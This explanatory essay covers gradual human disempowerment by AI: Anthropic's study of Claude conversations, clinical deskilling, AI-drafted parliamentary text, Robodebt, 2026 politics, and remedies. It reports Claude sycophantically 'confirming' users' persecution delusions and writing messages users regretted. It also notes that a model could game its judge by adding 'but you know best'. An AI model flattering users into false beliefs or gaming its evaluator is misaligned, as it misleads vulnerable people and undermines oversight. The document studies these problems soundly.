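Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day involving beliefs alone.

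The severe rates are also the least certain. Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts a moderate case rated as severe as a match. For actions, moderate ratings outnumber severe ones by about 50 to 1. If Opus rated 1% of the moderate cases as severe, those errors would make up about half of the severe total. On the other hand, Haiku's screening dropped about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

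The risk varied a lot by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for health and for society and culture. The figure was under 1% for software development, which accounted for around 40% of use.

In the conversations flagged for beliefs, Claude usually agreed too readily with something the user proposed, and seldom made things up itself. In some of the worst cases, users believed that intelligence agencies or relatives were persecuting them, and Claude told them that ordinary coincidences had "CONFIRMED" it. Claude also called users' partners toxic or narcissistic, and wrote romantic messages with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. Users mostly asked for these verdicts and messages, and rarely pushed back. Anthropic therefore thinks making Claude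 less sycophantic is necessary but won't be enough. Confirming a delusion is clearly a fault in the model, but it is harder to say what is wrong with writing a message that the user asked for.

### Potential and harm

A doctor controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what she knows about her own illness. Sharma and colleagues say this creates potential for disempowerment, but the patient loses nothing if the doctor acts in her interest. Their study measures potential rather than actual disempowerment because a transcript shows what a person asked and how Claude replied, but usually not what the person values or did next.

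Some users later told Claude what had happened. The researchers found signs that people had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had taken an action at odds with their values in 0.018%. These were about 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, and 2% of those with the same potential for actions at odds with the user's values. Some people had sent a message Claude wrote and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me".

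These figures probably miss many cases, since people who regret a message have little reason to return to the conversation and say so, and people who have adopted a false belief may never learn that it is false. But the flagged conversations surely include some harmless ones too. For example, a woman who has already decided to leave her job may ask for a resignation letter only to save time.

### Why did the flagged share rise?

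Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%.

People rated more conversations about risky topics over this period, but the flagged share also rose within those topics. Users may have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. Better models could also raise the share without anyone using Claude differently. For example, if 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations are flagged and another 400 are complaints about basic mistakes, a new model that eliminates 300 of the complaints leaves 700 rated conversations, and the flagged share rises from 5% to 7.1%.

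The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it happened over several months, which the release alone wouldn't explain. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. None of this rules out a real increase, but these data can't show how large it was.

### What users and preference models reward

Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to conversations in general, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. Ratings fell below average where there were signs that someone had acted on a value judgement or a script that wasn't really their own, partly because the researchers counted regret as one of those signs. People who seemed to have acted on a false belief still rated the conversation highly.

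A rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer. But if developers train on such ratings, they could reward answers that people will later regret. They usually train a preference model on people's choices to predict which answers people will like, then train the assistant to produce answers that this model scores highly.

To see what one of these preference models rewards, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over somebody's judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and Opus labelled an answer disempowering if it encouraged the user to hand over judgement. The researchers then took *N* of the answers at random and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. Suppose a share *p* of the answers are disempowering. If the model's scores don't depend on whether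 an answer is disempowering, the share among the winners stays at *p*. If it always scores disempowering answers below the others, one wins only when all *N* are disempowering, so the share falls to roughly *p* to the power *N*, or about 6% when *p* is one half and *N* is 4.

A preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers hardly changed the share. So it sometimes picked a disempowering answer when a better one was available, but it didn't favour such answers as strongly as users' ratings might suggest. Opus was also inconsistent as a judge, sometimes classifying the same advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best". A model trained on Opus's classifications might learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

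### Do skills fade?

People who rely on AI may also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths such as adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and software can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the software in the three months afterwards.

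That is a large drop for such a short time, and the study had no comparison group. The patients may have differed, especially if doctors chose when to switch the software on.

A newer trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

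| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but they showed no clear lasting improvement.

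The Norwegian trial is the stronger of the two because it removed the software, so doctors couldn't save it for particular patients. Like the other study, though, it lacked a comparison group, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. It could also have missed a decline in spotting very small growths. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, AI helps most with these growths, so doctors may also stop looking as hard for them. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better later performance among doctors who trained with AI, though they studied only six.

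Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as disempowerment when someone with GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. A patient might reasonably prefer a doctor who finds more growths with software, even if that doctor would find fewer without it. The loss becomes serious when the software fails and the doctor can no longer tell, or when people lose the habit of working out what they want.

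### How many people ask AI for advice?

A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that those who used it as a friend were lonelier. The researchers couldn't tell whether loneliness had led these people to AI, AI had made them lonelier, or something else explained both. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Most users didn't seem especially devoted to their AI companions, and in most countries medium ratings were more common than high or low ones.

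The 68% figure shows that asking AI for advice is common, but "advice" can mean anything from choosing a phone to leaving home. The Pew Research Center asked a narrower question and found that 10% of American adults, and 20% of those under 30, use chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI as a secret confidant*. The two surveys also covered different ages and countries, so the gap isn't due only to wording.

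People may not benefit much from following an AI's personal advice. Sharma and colleagues cite two sets of randomised trials of sustained conversations with AI. Participants in one set readily followed the AI's personal advice, but neither set found a discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing.

### Politicians who read out AI's words

In September 2026 *The Economist* estimated that AI had helped draft about one in ten words spoken in British parliamentary debates (Jutarnji list, *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore*, 2026, in Croatian translation). In Canada's House of Commons, the AI detector Pangram flagged as much as 20%. Ritchie and Baxter (2026) found that some Canadian members flatly denied using AI for their statements, while others called it useful for research (*MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons*).

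Politicians also use AI to help write formal proposals. Delaryd (2026) reports in *Allt fler motioner skrivs med AI* that nearly one in ten Swedish motions, in which members propose what parliament should do, contained AI-written text during the latest parliamentary year. No politician disclosed it in any of these roughly 300 motions. The figures come from a detector that Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) built for *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*. They trained it on parliamentary documents from before ChatGPT and on versions that AI models wrote from summaries of those documents. They found that undisclosed use rose steadily from 2022 in both Sweden's motions and the British Parliament's written statements.

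The Canadian journalist Dale Smith is sceptical of such figures. In *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos* (2026), he notes that detectors make mistakes and that Canadian MPs already read out so much formulaic text that a detector might take it for AI writing.

A small study of the Welsh parliament, the Senedd, partly answers this question. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, Allen (2026) ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 300 extracts from before ChatGPT and 300 similar ones from afterwards. Pangram flagged none of the earlier extracts, which suggests a false alarm rate of no more than about 1%. Among the later extracts, it flagged 1% of those from 2024–25, 15% from early 2026 and 27% from after the 2026 election. Some of the flagged extracts were prepared answers from government ministers.

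Smith's other point, that many members weren't using their own words even before AI, is harder to answer. Party leaders' offices supply members with talking points, and civil servants write speeches for some of them. A member who switches from her party's script to an AI's may have given up no judgement of her own. She might even say more of what she thinks, if she tells the AI what to argue. Detecting AI-written text doesn't show who chose the position it argues for. In Sweden, too, a member could have settled on a motion's proposal long before asking AI to write it up.

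### When reliance costs people influence

Sharma and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment could happen whether or not much of what they measured is present. A worker who sees the world clearly and acts on her own values can still lose her job to a machine, and her bargaining power with it, while someone can let Claude write all his love letters without losing any say over the government.

Private reliance on AI could weaken people's collective influence only if it extended to the decisions through which they exercise that influence, such as how to vote or what to tell an official. So far, people mostly haven't relied on AI for these decisions. Even shortly before the 2026 midterms, Americans hardly ever asked Claude how to vote.

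To change the result, the mistakes would also have to favour one side. Suppose 10,000 residents vote on the bypass, and 500 of them let an assistant choose for them. For 100 of the 500, it picks the side they would have rejected after thinking it over. If these mistakes split evenly, they cancel out. If they all favour the bypass, the margin shifts by 200 votes, or two percentage points. A sycophantic assistant would tend to strengthen what each person already believed, which could make the town angrier without changing the total much. A slant in the same direction for all users is more likely to change the result, even when each user would barely notice it.

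People would also have to be unable or unwilling to take their judgement back. Sensible deference differs most from harmful dependence on this point. One resident asks an assistant to explain the traffic forecasts, checks a couple of them against the council's report, and votes based on how much she minds the noise. She has deferred on a technical question but still decided for herself what matters to her. Another asks the assistant how to vote, can't explain his vote, and would ask again next time even if the assistant had misled him. Davidson would reply that the second resident may still get a better result if the assistant is aligned and wiser than he is, but the resident can't tell whether it is.

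In the Claude study, about one conversation in 2,500 showed severe reliance, with users saying, for instance, that they couldn't get through the day without Claude. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the person seemed to have no other support left, or had rejected it. These people need help, but there are probably too few of them to change how a country governs itself.

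Even a few officials who defer to AI could sway a decision that affects everyone. The Los Angeles air quality board's vote on heating rules was so close that two members could have settled it by letting an AI assistant decide for them, though there is no sign that any member did. Researchers could test whether officials do this by giving them realistic cases to decide, some with an assistant that favours one side and some with one that favours the other, and measuring how far their decisions follow the assistant's.

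## Could a slow loss of influence be noticed and reversed?

To notice a gradual loss of influence across a society, someone has to collect the same measures for years. A test of whether officials defer to an AI assistant would catch such a loss only in one office at one time. Reversing the loss also takes institutions that still respond when the measures show it.

### What could people measure?

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes measures of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Some already exist in 2026, mostly because people wanted them for other reasons.

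| Proposed measure | What exists in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Regular official figures in the United States |
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | No standard figure, since national accounts treat AI as capital |
| Major company decisions made mainly by AI, and AI spending that nobody supervises | Apparently no regular figures |
| Share of popular content that people created | Detector studies of particular sources, such as parliamentary speeches |
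| How common and how deep relationships with AI are | Occasional surveys, such as Gallup's and Pew's |
| AI's influence on its users | Companies' studies of their own chatbots, such as Anthropic's |
| Complexity of legislation | Researchers can calculate it from published laws |
| AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces | Some data on court filings and speeches, very little on security forces |
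| Whether voting and similar mechanisms still affect outcomes | Occasional academic studies |

The biggest gaps are in company decisions and security forces, which are central to the argument that institutions could stop needing people. The complexity of laws is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because they can get longer for many reasons and AI can also help people understand them.

Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how power in one system turns into power in another, for example through lobbying. The publication Transformer covers part of this with a public tracker of AI money in American elections. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, uses it to put 2026 spending by AI-focused campaign groups at $72.3 million, while another tracker's total is $79 million. The totals differ by about 9% even though campaign groups have to report this spending by law, so estimates of how much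 AI influences a minister's decisions will probably be much rougher.

### Good results without influence

Under relative disempowerment, GDP could grow quickly while a growing share of economic activity served AI operations instead of people. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares the cultural version of this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many of their artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but their cultures remain marginal within modern states.

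Satisfaction is a poor measure of influence for a similar reason. Suppose two town councils each make 100 decisions a year, and in each town an AI planning system recommends what most residents want in 85 of them. In the first town, officials side with the residents in 12 of the other 15, so residents get their way 97 times. In the second, officials always follow the system, so residents get their way 85 times. Residents of both towns would probably be fairly content if surveyed. But residents of the second town have no influence over the decisions, and they may not discover this until they want something the system doesn't recommend.

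The 15 disagreements are therefore the best place to look, but they are too few to reveal a slow change quickly. If the first town's record fell from 12 in 15 to 9 in 15, the drop might be chance. A town whose officials still sided with residents 80% of the time would have a record of 9 or fewer in about one year in 16. It could take several years to be confident of a decline, and if the system gradually changed what residents wanted, there would be fewer disagreements to count.

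### Robodebt

Noticing a problem doesn't necessarily lead anyone to fix it. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated process called Robodebt to demand money back from people who had received welfare benefits. According to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the process relied heavily on income averaging, which assumes that a person's income over a long period was earned evenly. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the commission, pointed out in The Conversation that this assumption is unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time jobs. It works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

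Suppose a student works for half the year, earns $26,000 and claims no benefits. She then stops working and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging her income over the year makes it look as if she earned $1,000 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200 (a simplified rule), the system calculates that she should have received only $100 a fortnight and bills her for $5,200. She actually owes nothing, and anyone who knew when she had worked could confirm this with simple arithmetic.

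The Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says that victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts raised concerns about the scheme for almost five years. The government that made this statement had replaced the one responsible for the scheme, so it had a political reason to be harsh. But Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* also describes several inquiries by oversight agencies and numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging, none of which stopped the scheme. A tribunal could cancel one person's debt without making the department change its method for everyone else.

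According to Mortgage Business, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, an average of over A$30 million a month. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in late 2019, more than four years after it began, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020.

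Finding out how it had happened took longer. The royal commission began in August 2022, after a new government was elected promising to hold one. By the time it reported in July 2023, it had heard 115 witnesses and the government had produced over 958,000 documents, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

Robodebt used simple arithmetic, so it is only a rough guide to how governments would handle mistakes by AI. An AI system's mistakes could take longer to correct because they may vary from case to case, with no single formula for a court to reject. But people who receive a false debt notice can now use AI to help them appeal.

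The case also gives a reason to doubt Greenblatt's and Davidson's hope that honest AI advisers would prevent a drift. The royal commission heard evidence that officials had ignored advice about whether the scheme was legal, and they might have ignored the same advice from an AI. But the reversal is some evidence that explicit control can work for people with little economic power. Welfare recipients got their money back through the courts, and an election led to a full inquiry. Both remedies depended on the government obeying judges and voters, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments might eventually stop doing so.

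### The political response in 2026

Voters and politicians also responded to AI in 2026, before any comparable scandal. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judged that industry campaign groups did poorly in the US midterm elections while pro-safety groups "won big". Leading the Future, an industry network that wants light regulation, spent $4.8 million on a Republican candidate in South Carolina's Senate race, and she lost. That was the most the network spent on any competitive race in the general election, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

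It's hard to know how much AI affected these results, because Democrats won almost everywhere. Most Republicans backed by either side of the AI spending contest lost. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication had records favourable to AI. Without the equivalent figure for Republicans who kept their seats, we can't tell whether those records hurt them. Pro-safety spending didn't always work either. Public First, a network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores in a New York primary, but he lost to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety.

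Polls differ widely on how much voters cared about AI. In Mills (2026), *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, a Republican pollster reports that AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1%. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Both could be right if the first poll asked for the single most important issue, since a voter can have several major concerns. Andrew Mamo, a campaign adviser, said voters felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". His impression is closer to the worry about lost influence than either percentage, but it is only one adviser's account.

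The clearest evidence of working feedback comes from local votes on data centres. Voters in 41 places decided directly on specific measures that could affect what gets built, and the side opposing development won in 40. But people may oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills, without worrying about who makes decisions in government or business.

Hashim expects Congress to pass a law with tough safety standards and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, but the president would have to sign it. Such a law would mainly address model misalignment. It might not give workers more bargaining power or help the planning office find out what residents think about the bypass.

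The response also shows some limits to money's political influence. Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. This counts against a simple version of the claim that companies will turn wealth into favourable policy, though it doesn't rule out influence through lobbying or through legislators' fear of well-funded opponents. Both sides of the contest also had backing from within the AI industry, so the groups calling for safeguards weren't entirely independent of it.

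### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in AI's abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's abilities improved.

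OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a way to preserve individual agency as well as humanity's control. Altman and Brockman also doubt that alignment would be enough, which puts them closer to Kulveit than to Davidson on this point. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as writing that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

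For now this is a proposal, and rival companies would have to accept it and let others check their compliance. Brockman is also among the biggest donors to Leading the Future, so it is uncertain how much binding regulation OpenAI's leaders would support. Even if every company agreed, a limit on superhuman ability wouldn't stop firms from replacing people with much cheaper AI that is about as capable, and the economic part of the gradual disempowerment argument depends only on this kind of replacement.

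### Do crises crowd out slow problems?

Voters in 2026 acted most decisively on data centres, which they can see. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that in a future where highly capable AI systems select the information officials and the public receive, governments will increasingly neglect problems that are slow and hard to see. If those systems favour whatever attracts attention, governments will spend their money on visible emergencies, and experts on slow problems will be reassigned to the latest crisis or leave. Officials will then delegate more to AI, and the values they built into it will stay fixed while people's moral views change. Eventually nobody will have the expertise to challenge the systems, although people will still vote and politicians will still approve budgets.

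In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity to govern falls past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. With standard remedies, such as formal ways to contest AI decisions, this takes 25 to 35 years. These figures come from a model, not from measurements of how quickly real institutions decline.

A simpler example shows why a remedy might delay the decline without preventing it if the people lost are never replaced. An office has 20 specialists in long-term problems and needs at least 10 to train newcomers. Each year, emergencies drive away 5% of them. Without replacements, the office falls below 10 after 14 years. Halving the loss rate extends this to 28 years. But if the office hires one specialist a year, it can keep all 20 indefinitely, because one is 5% of 20.

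Sahoo argues that a slow loss of influence won't be noticed and reversed, because rebuilding expertise competes for money with both emergencies and efficient AI. This is plausible for an office whose budget depends on news coverage. It is less convincing as a general rule, since a crisis can also draw attention to slow problems. The Robodebt commission began with a faulty calculation and uncovered many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

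To protect long-term work, Sahoo recommends constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority can change. This would keep the specialists employed, but it would tie up money that a government might urgently need elsewhere. The protected office would also have less reason to respond to the public, so voters might struggle to correct it if it used the money badly.

### Limits on delegation

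*Gradual Disempowerment* says restrictions on AI's influence are likely to be "stopgaps", partly because countries compete. Also, the more value is lost to a restriction, the more people gain by evading it. A stopgap could still be worthwhile if it gives people time to find something better.

One such measure is to require people to make or approve certain decisions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose safety levels for public institutions, with stricter rules as AI takes on more important work. If a court moved from using AI for internal research memos to using it for bail recommendations, it would have to tell the people affected, keep full records of the system's reasoning, have a person sign off on each decision, and allow appeals. These rules are meant to restore people's ability to challenge decisions.

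No trial has shown that these safety levels work, and Robodebt is a reason for doubt. People were in charge throughout, but that didn't stop the scheme. Approving every case also takes a lot of staff. If an agency uses AI to decide a million cases a year and a proper review takes half an hour, it needs more than 300 full-time reviewers. With fewer, reviewers may approve cases they haven't really read.

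Checking a random sample of decisions takes much less work than checking all of them. If 5% of the decisions contain the same kind of mistake, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want agencies to keep standard decision records that auditors can search across cases, which would make sampling easier. But somebody still has to recognise the mistake and have the authority to stop the system. The tribunals that ruled against income averaging lacked that authority.

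The public would then depend on the reviewers, who may lose the skill to recognise a bad decision if they never decide cases from scratch. Sahoo would therefore reserve some important decisions for people, even when AI could decide better, to maintain that skill. A patient waiting for treatment or a family waiting for a benefit might reasonably object to a worse or slower decision made so that officials can practise.

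### Taxes on AI use

A tax on AI could replace some of the revenue that governments lose when people stop earning wages. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* cites a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise:

maximum revenue as a share of GDP = (1 − *α*) ÷ [1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)]

Here *α* is capital's share of income, and *ε* is how strongly taxable work responds to tax. With *ε* set to 1 for illustration, the maximum is 37.5% of GDP when labour receives 60% of income, and about 9% when it receives 10%.

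The proposed tax is a percentage surcharge on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies count when they bill customers. Countries would collect it where people use the AI, so a country without its own AI companies would still get revenue. The companies that rent out computing power would check how many tokens an AI company had processed. If that failed, the fallback would be a standard rate based on average use, and the last resort would be a more intrusive audit. Nobody has tested the full system. The proposal is a research agenda, and it lists models that people run on their own machines as an unsolved problem.

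The token tax would apply only to final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment. This seriously weakens it as a response to automation, because a firm that replaces an accountant with AI is buying a business service and would pay no tax. Even if the tax did apply, it would raise little from cheap AI. Suppose the accountant earned $50,000 and paid $15,000 in tax, and the AI costs $10,000 a year. A 10% surcharge would raise $1,000, and replacing the lost revenue would require a rate of 150%.

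Unlike a tax on AI profits, a tax on final consumption has the advantage of giving the state a reason to want people to have money to spend on AI services. That reason is weak if most of their money comes from the state, since the government would only be collecting part of its own payments. A government that relied on the tax would also benefit from greater use of AI, and might hesitate to restrict harmful uses. It would have to trust a few large computing companies to report how much tax was due, and would take on the burdens that redistribution shifts to it.

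### Public input into model rules

If a company's values influence how a ministry's AI drafts policy, the public could help write the rules the model follows. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite work in which representative samples of the public drafted a constitution for an AI model. The resulting models did about as well on safety tests as models with rules written by developers, and showed less bias. This is promising evidence that ordinary people can write usable rules, but not that a government using such a model would serve its citizens better.

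Taiwan provides evidence of an effect outside the laboratory, though the rules at issue were for social media platforms rather than for a model. In 2024, after deepfake advertisements impersonating public figures spread on social media, the government brought together 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online discussion rooms. An AI system combined their proposals the same day. The citizens wanted platforms to be liable for deepfakes of people who hadn't consented, labels on unsigned advertisements, and slower service for platforms that refused to comply. A law passed with support from several parties, and impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year.

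This is a good example of public input affecting a decision and the decision changing something people cared about. There was no comparison country, so the fall may have had other causes, but 94% is a large drop to explain without the law. One of Guzman Piedrahita's co-authors, Audrey Tang, was Taiwan's digital minister when the assembly met, so the account doesn't come from a neutral observer. The problem was also unusually suitable for an assembly, because hardly anyone apart from the scammers benefits from fake advertisements, whereas people disagree deeply about how an AI should discuss a strike or abortion.

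An assembly's influence also depends on who chooses the question and who acts on the answer. A company could consult the public about its model's tone while privately deciding which kinds of request the model refuses. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that regulators should adopt an assembly's recommendations or publicly explain why not. They also want different societies to be able to set different rules. This would prevent one country's assembly from deciding for everyone, but each country would need the means to adapt its models.

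### Aligning AI and institutions together

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' full-stack alignment is more ambitious, because it would change what institutions aim for as well as the AI they use. The draft *Co‑aligning AI and Institutions* criticises standard economic tools for treating people's preferences as fixed and for inferring what people want from what they choose, since a company can manipulate those choices. It also describes written instructions for AI models as inadequate. Instead, it proposes representing people's values and norms in an explicit, structured form that both institutions and AI systems could use.

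This is an attempt to repair the first stage of the loop, where people's wishes enter an institution. In the bypass consultation, officials might record how many people support the road and also that residents want children to be able to walk to school safely. Even if few letters mentioned the footpath, an AI system comparing routes could then flag any that cut it off, which a count of letters for and against the road would miss.

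The draft discusses five case studies, from AI negotiation to democratic regulation, but it doesn't report results showing that institutions work better this way, so the approach is much less tested than public assemblies. The approach would also make people depend on whoever records their values and decides how to resolve conflicts between them. If the town never updated its record, officials could keep protecting the old school route after the school had moved. Sahoo expects a larger version of this problem when values become fixed in AI systems. Regular reviews would help if residents could still change the record without asking the same AI system what they ought to value.
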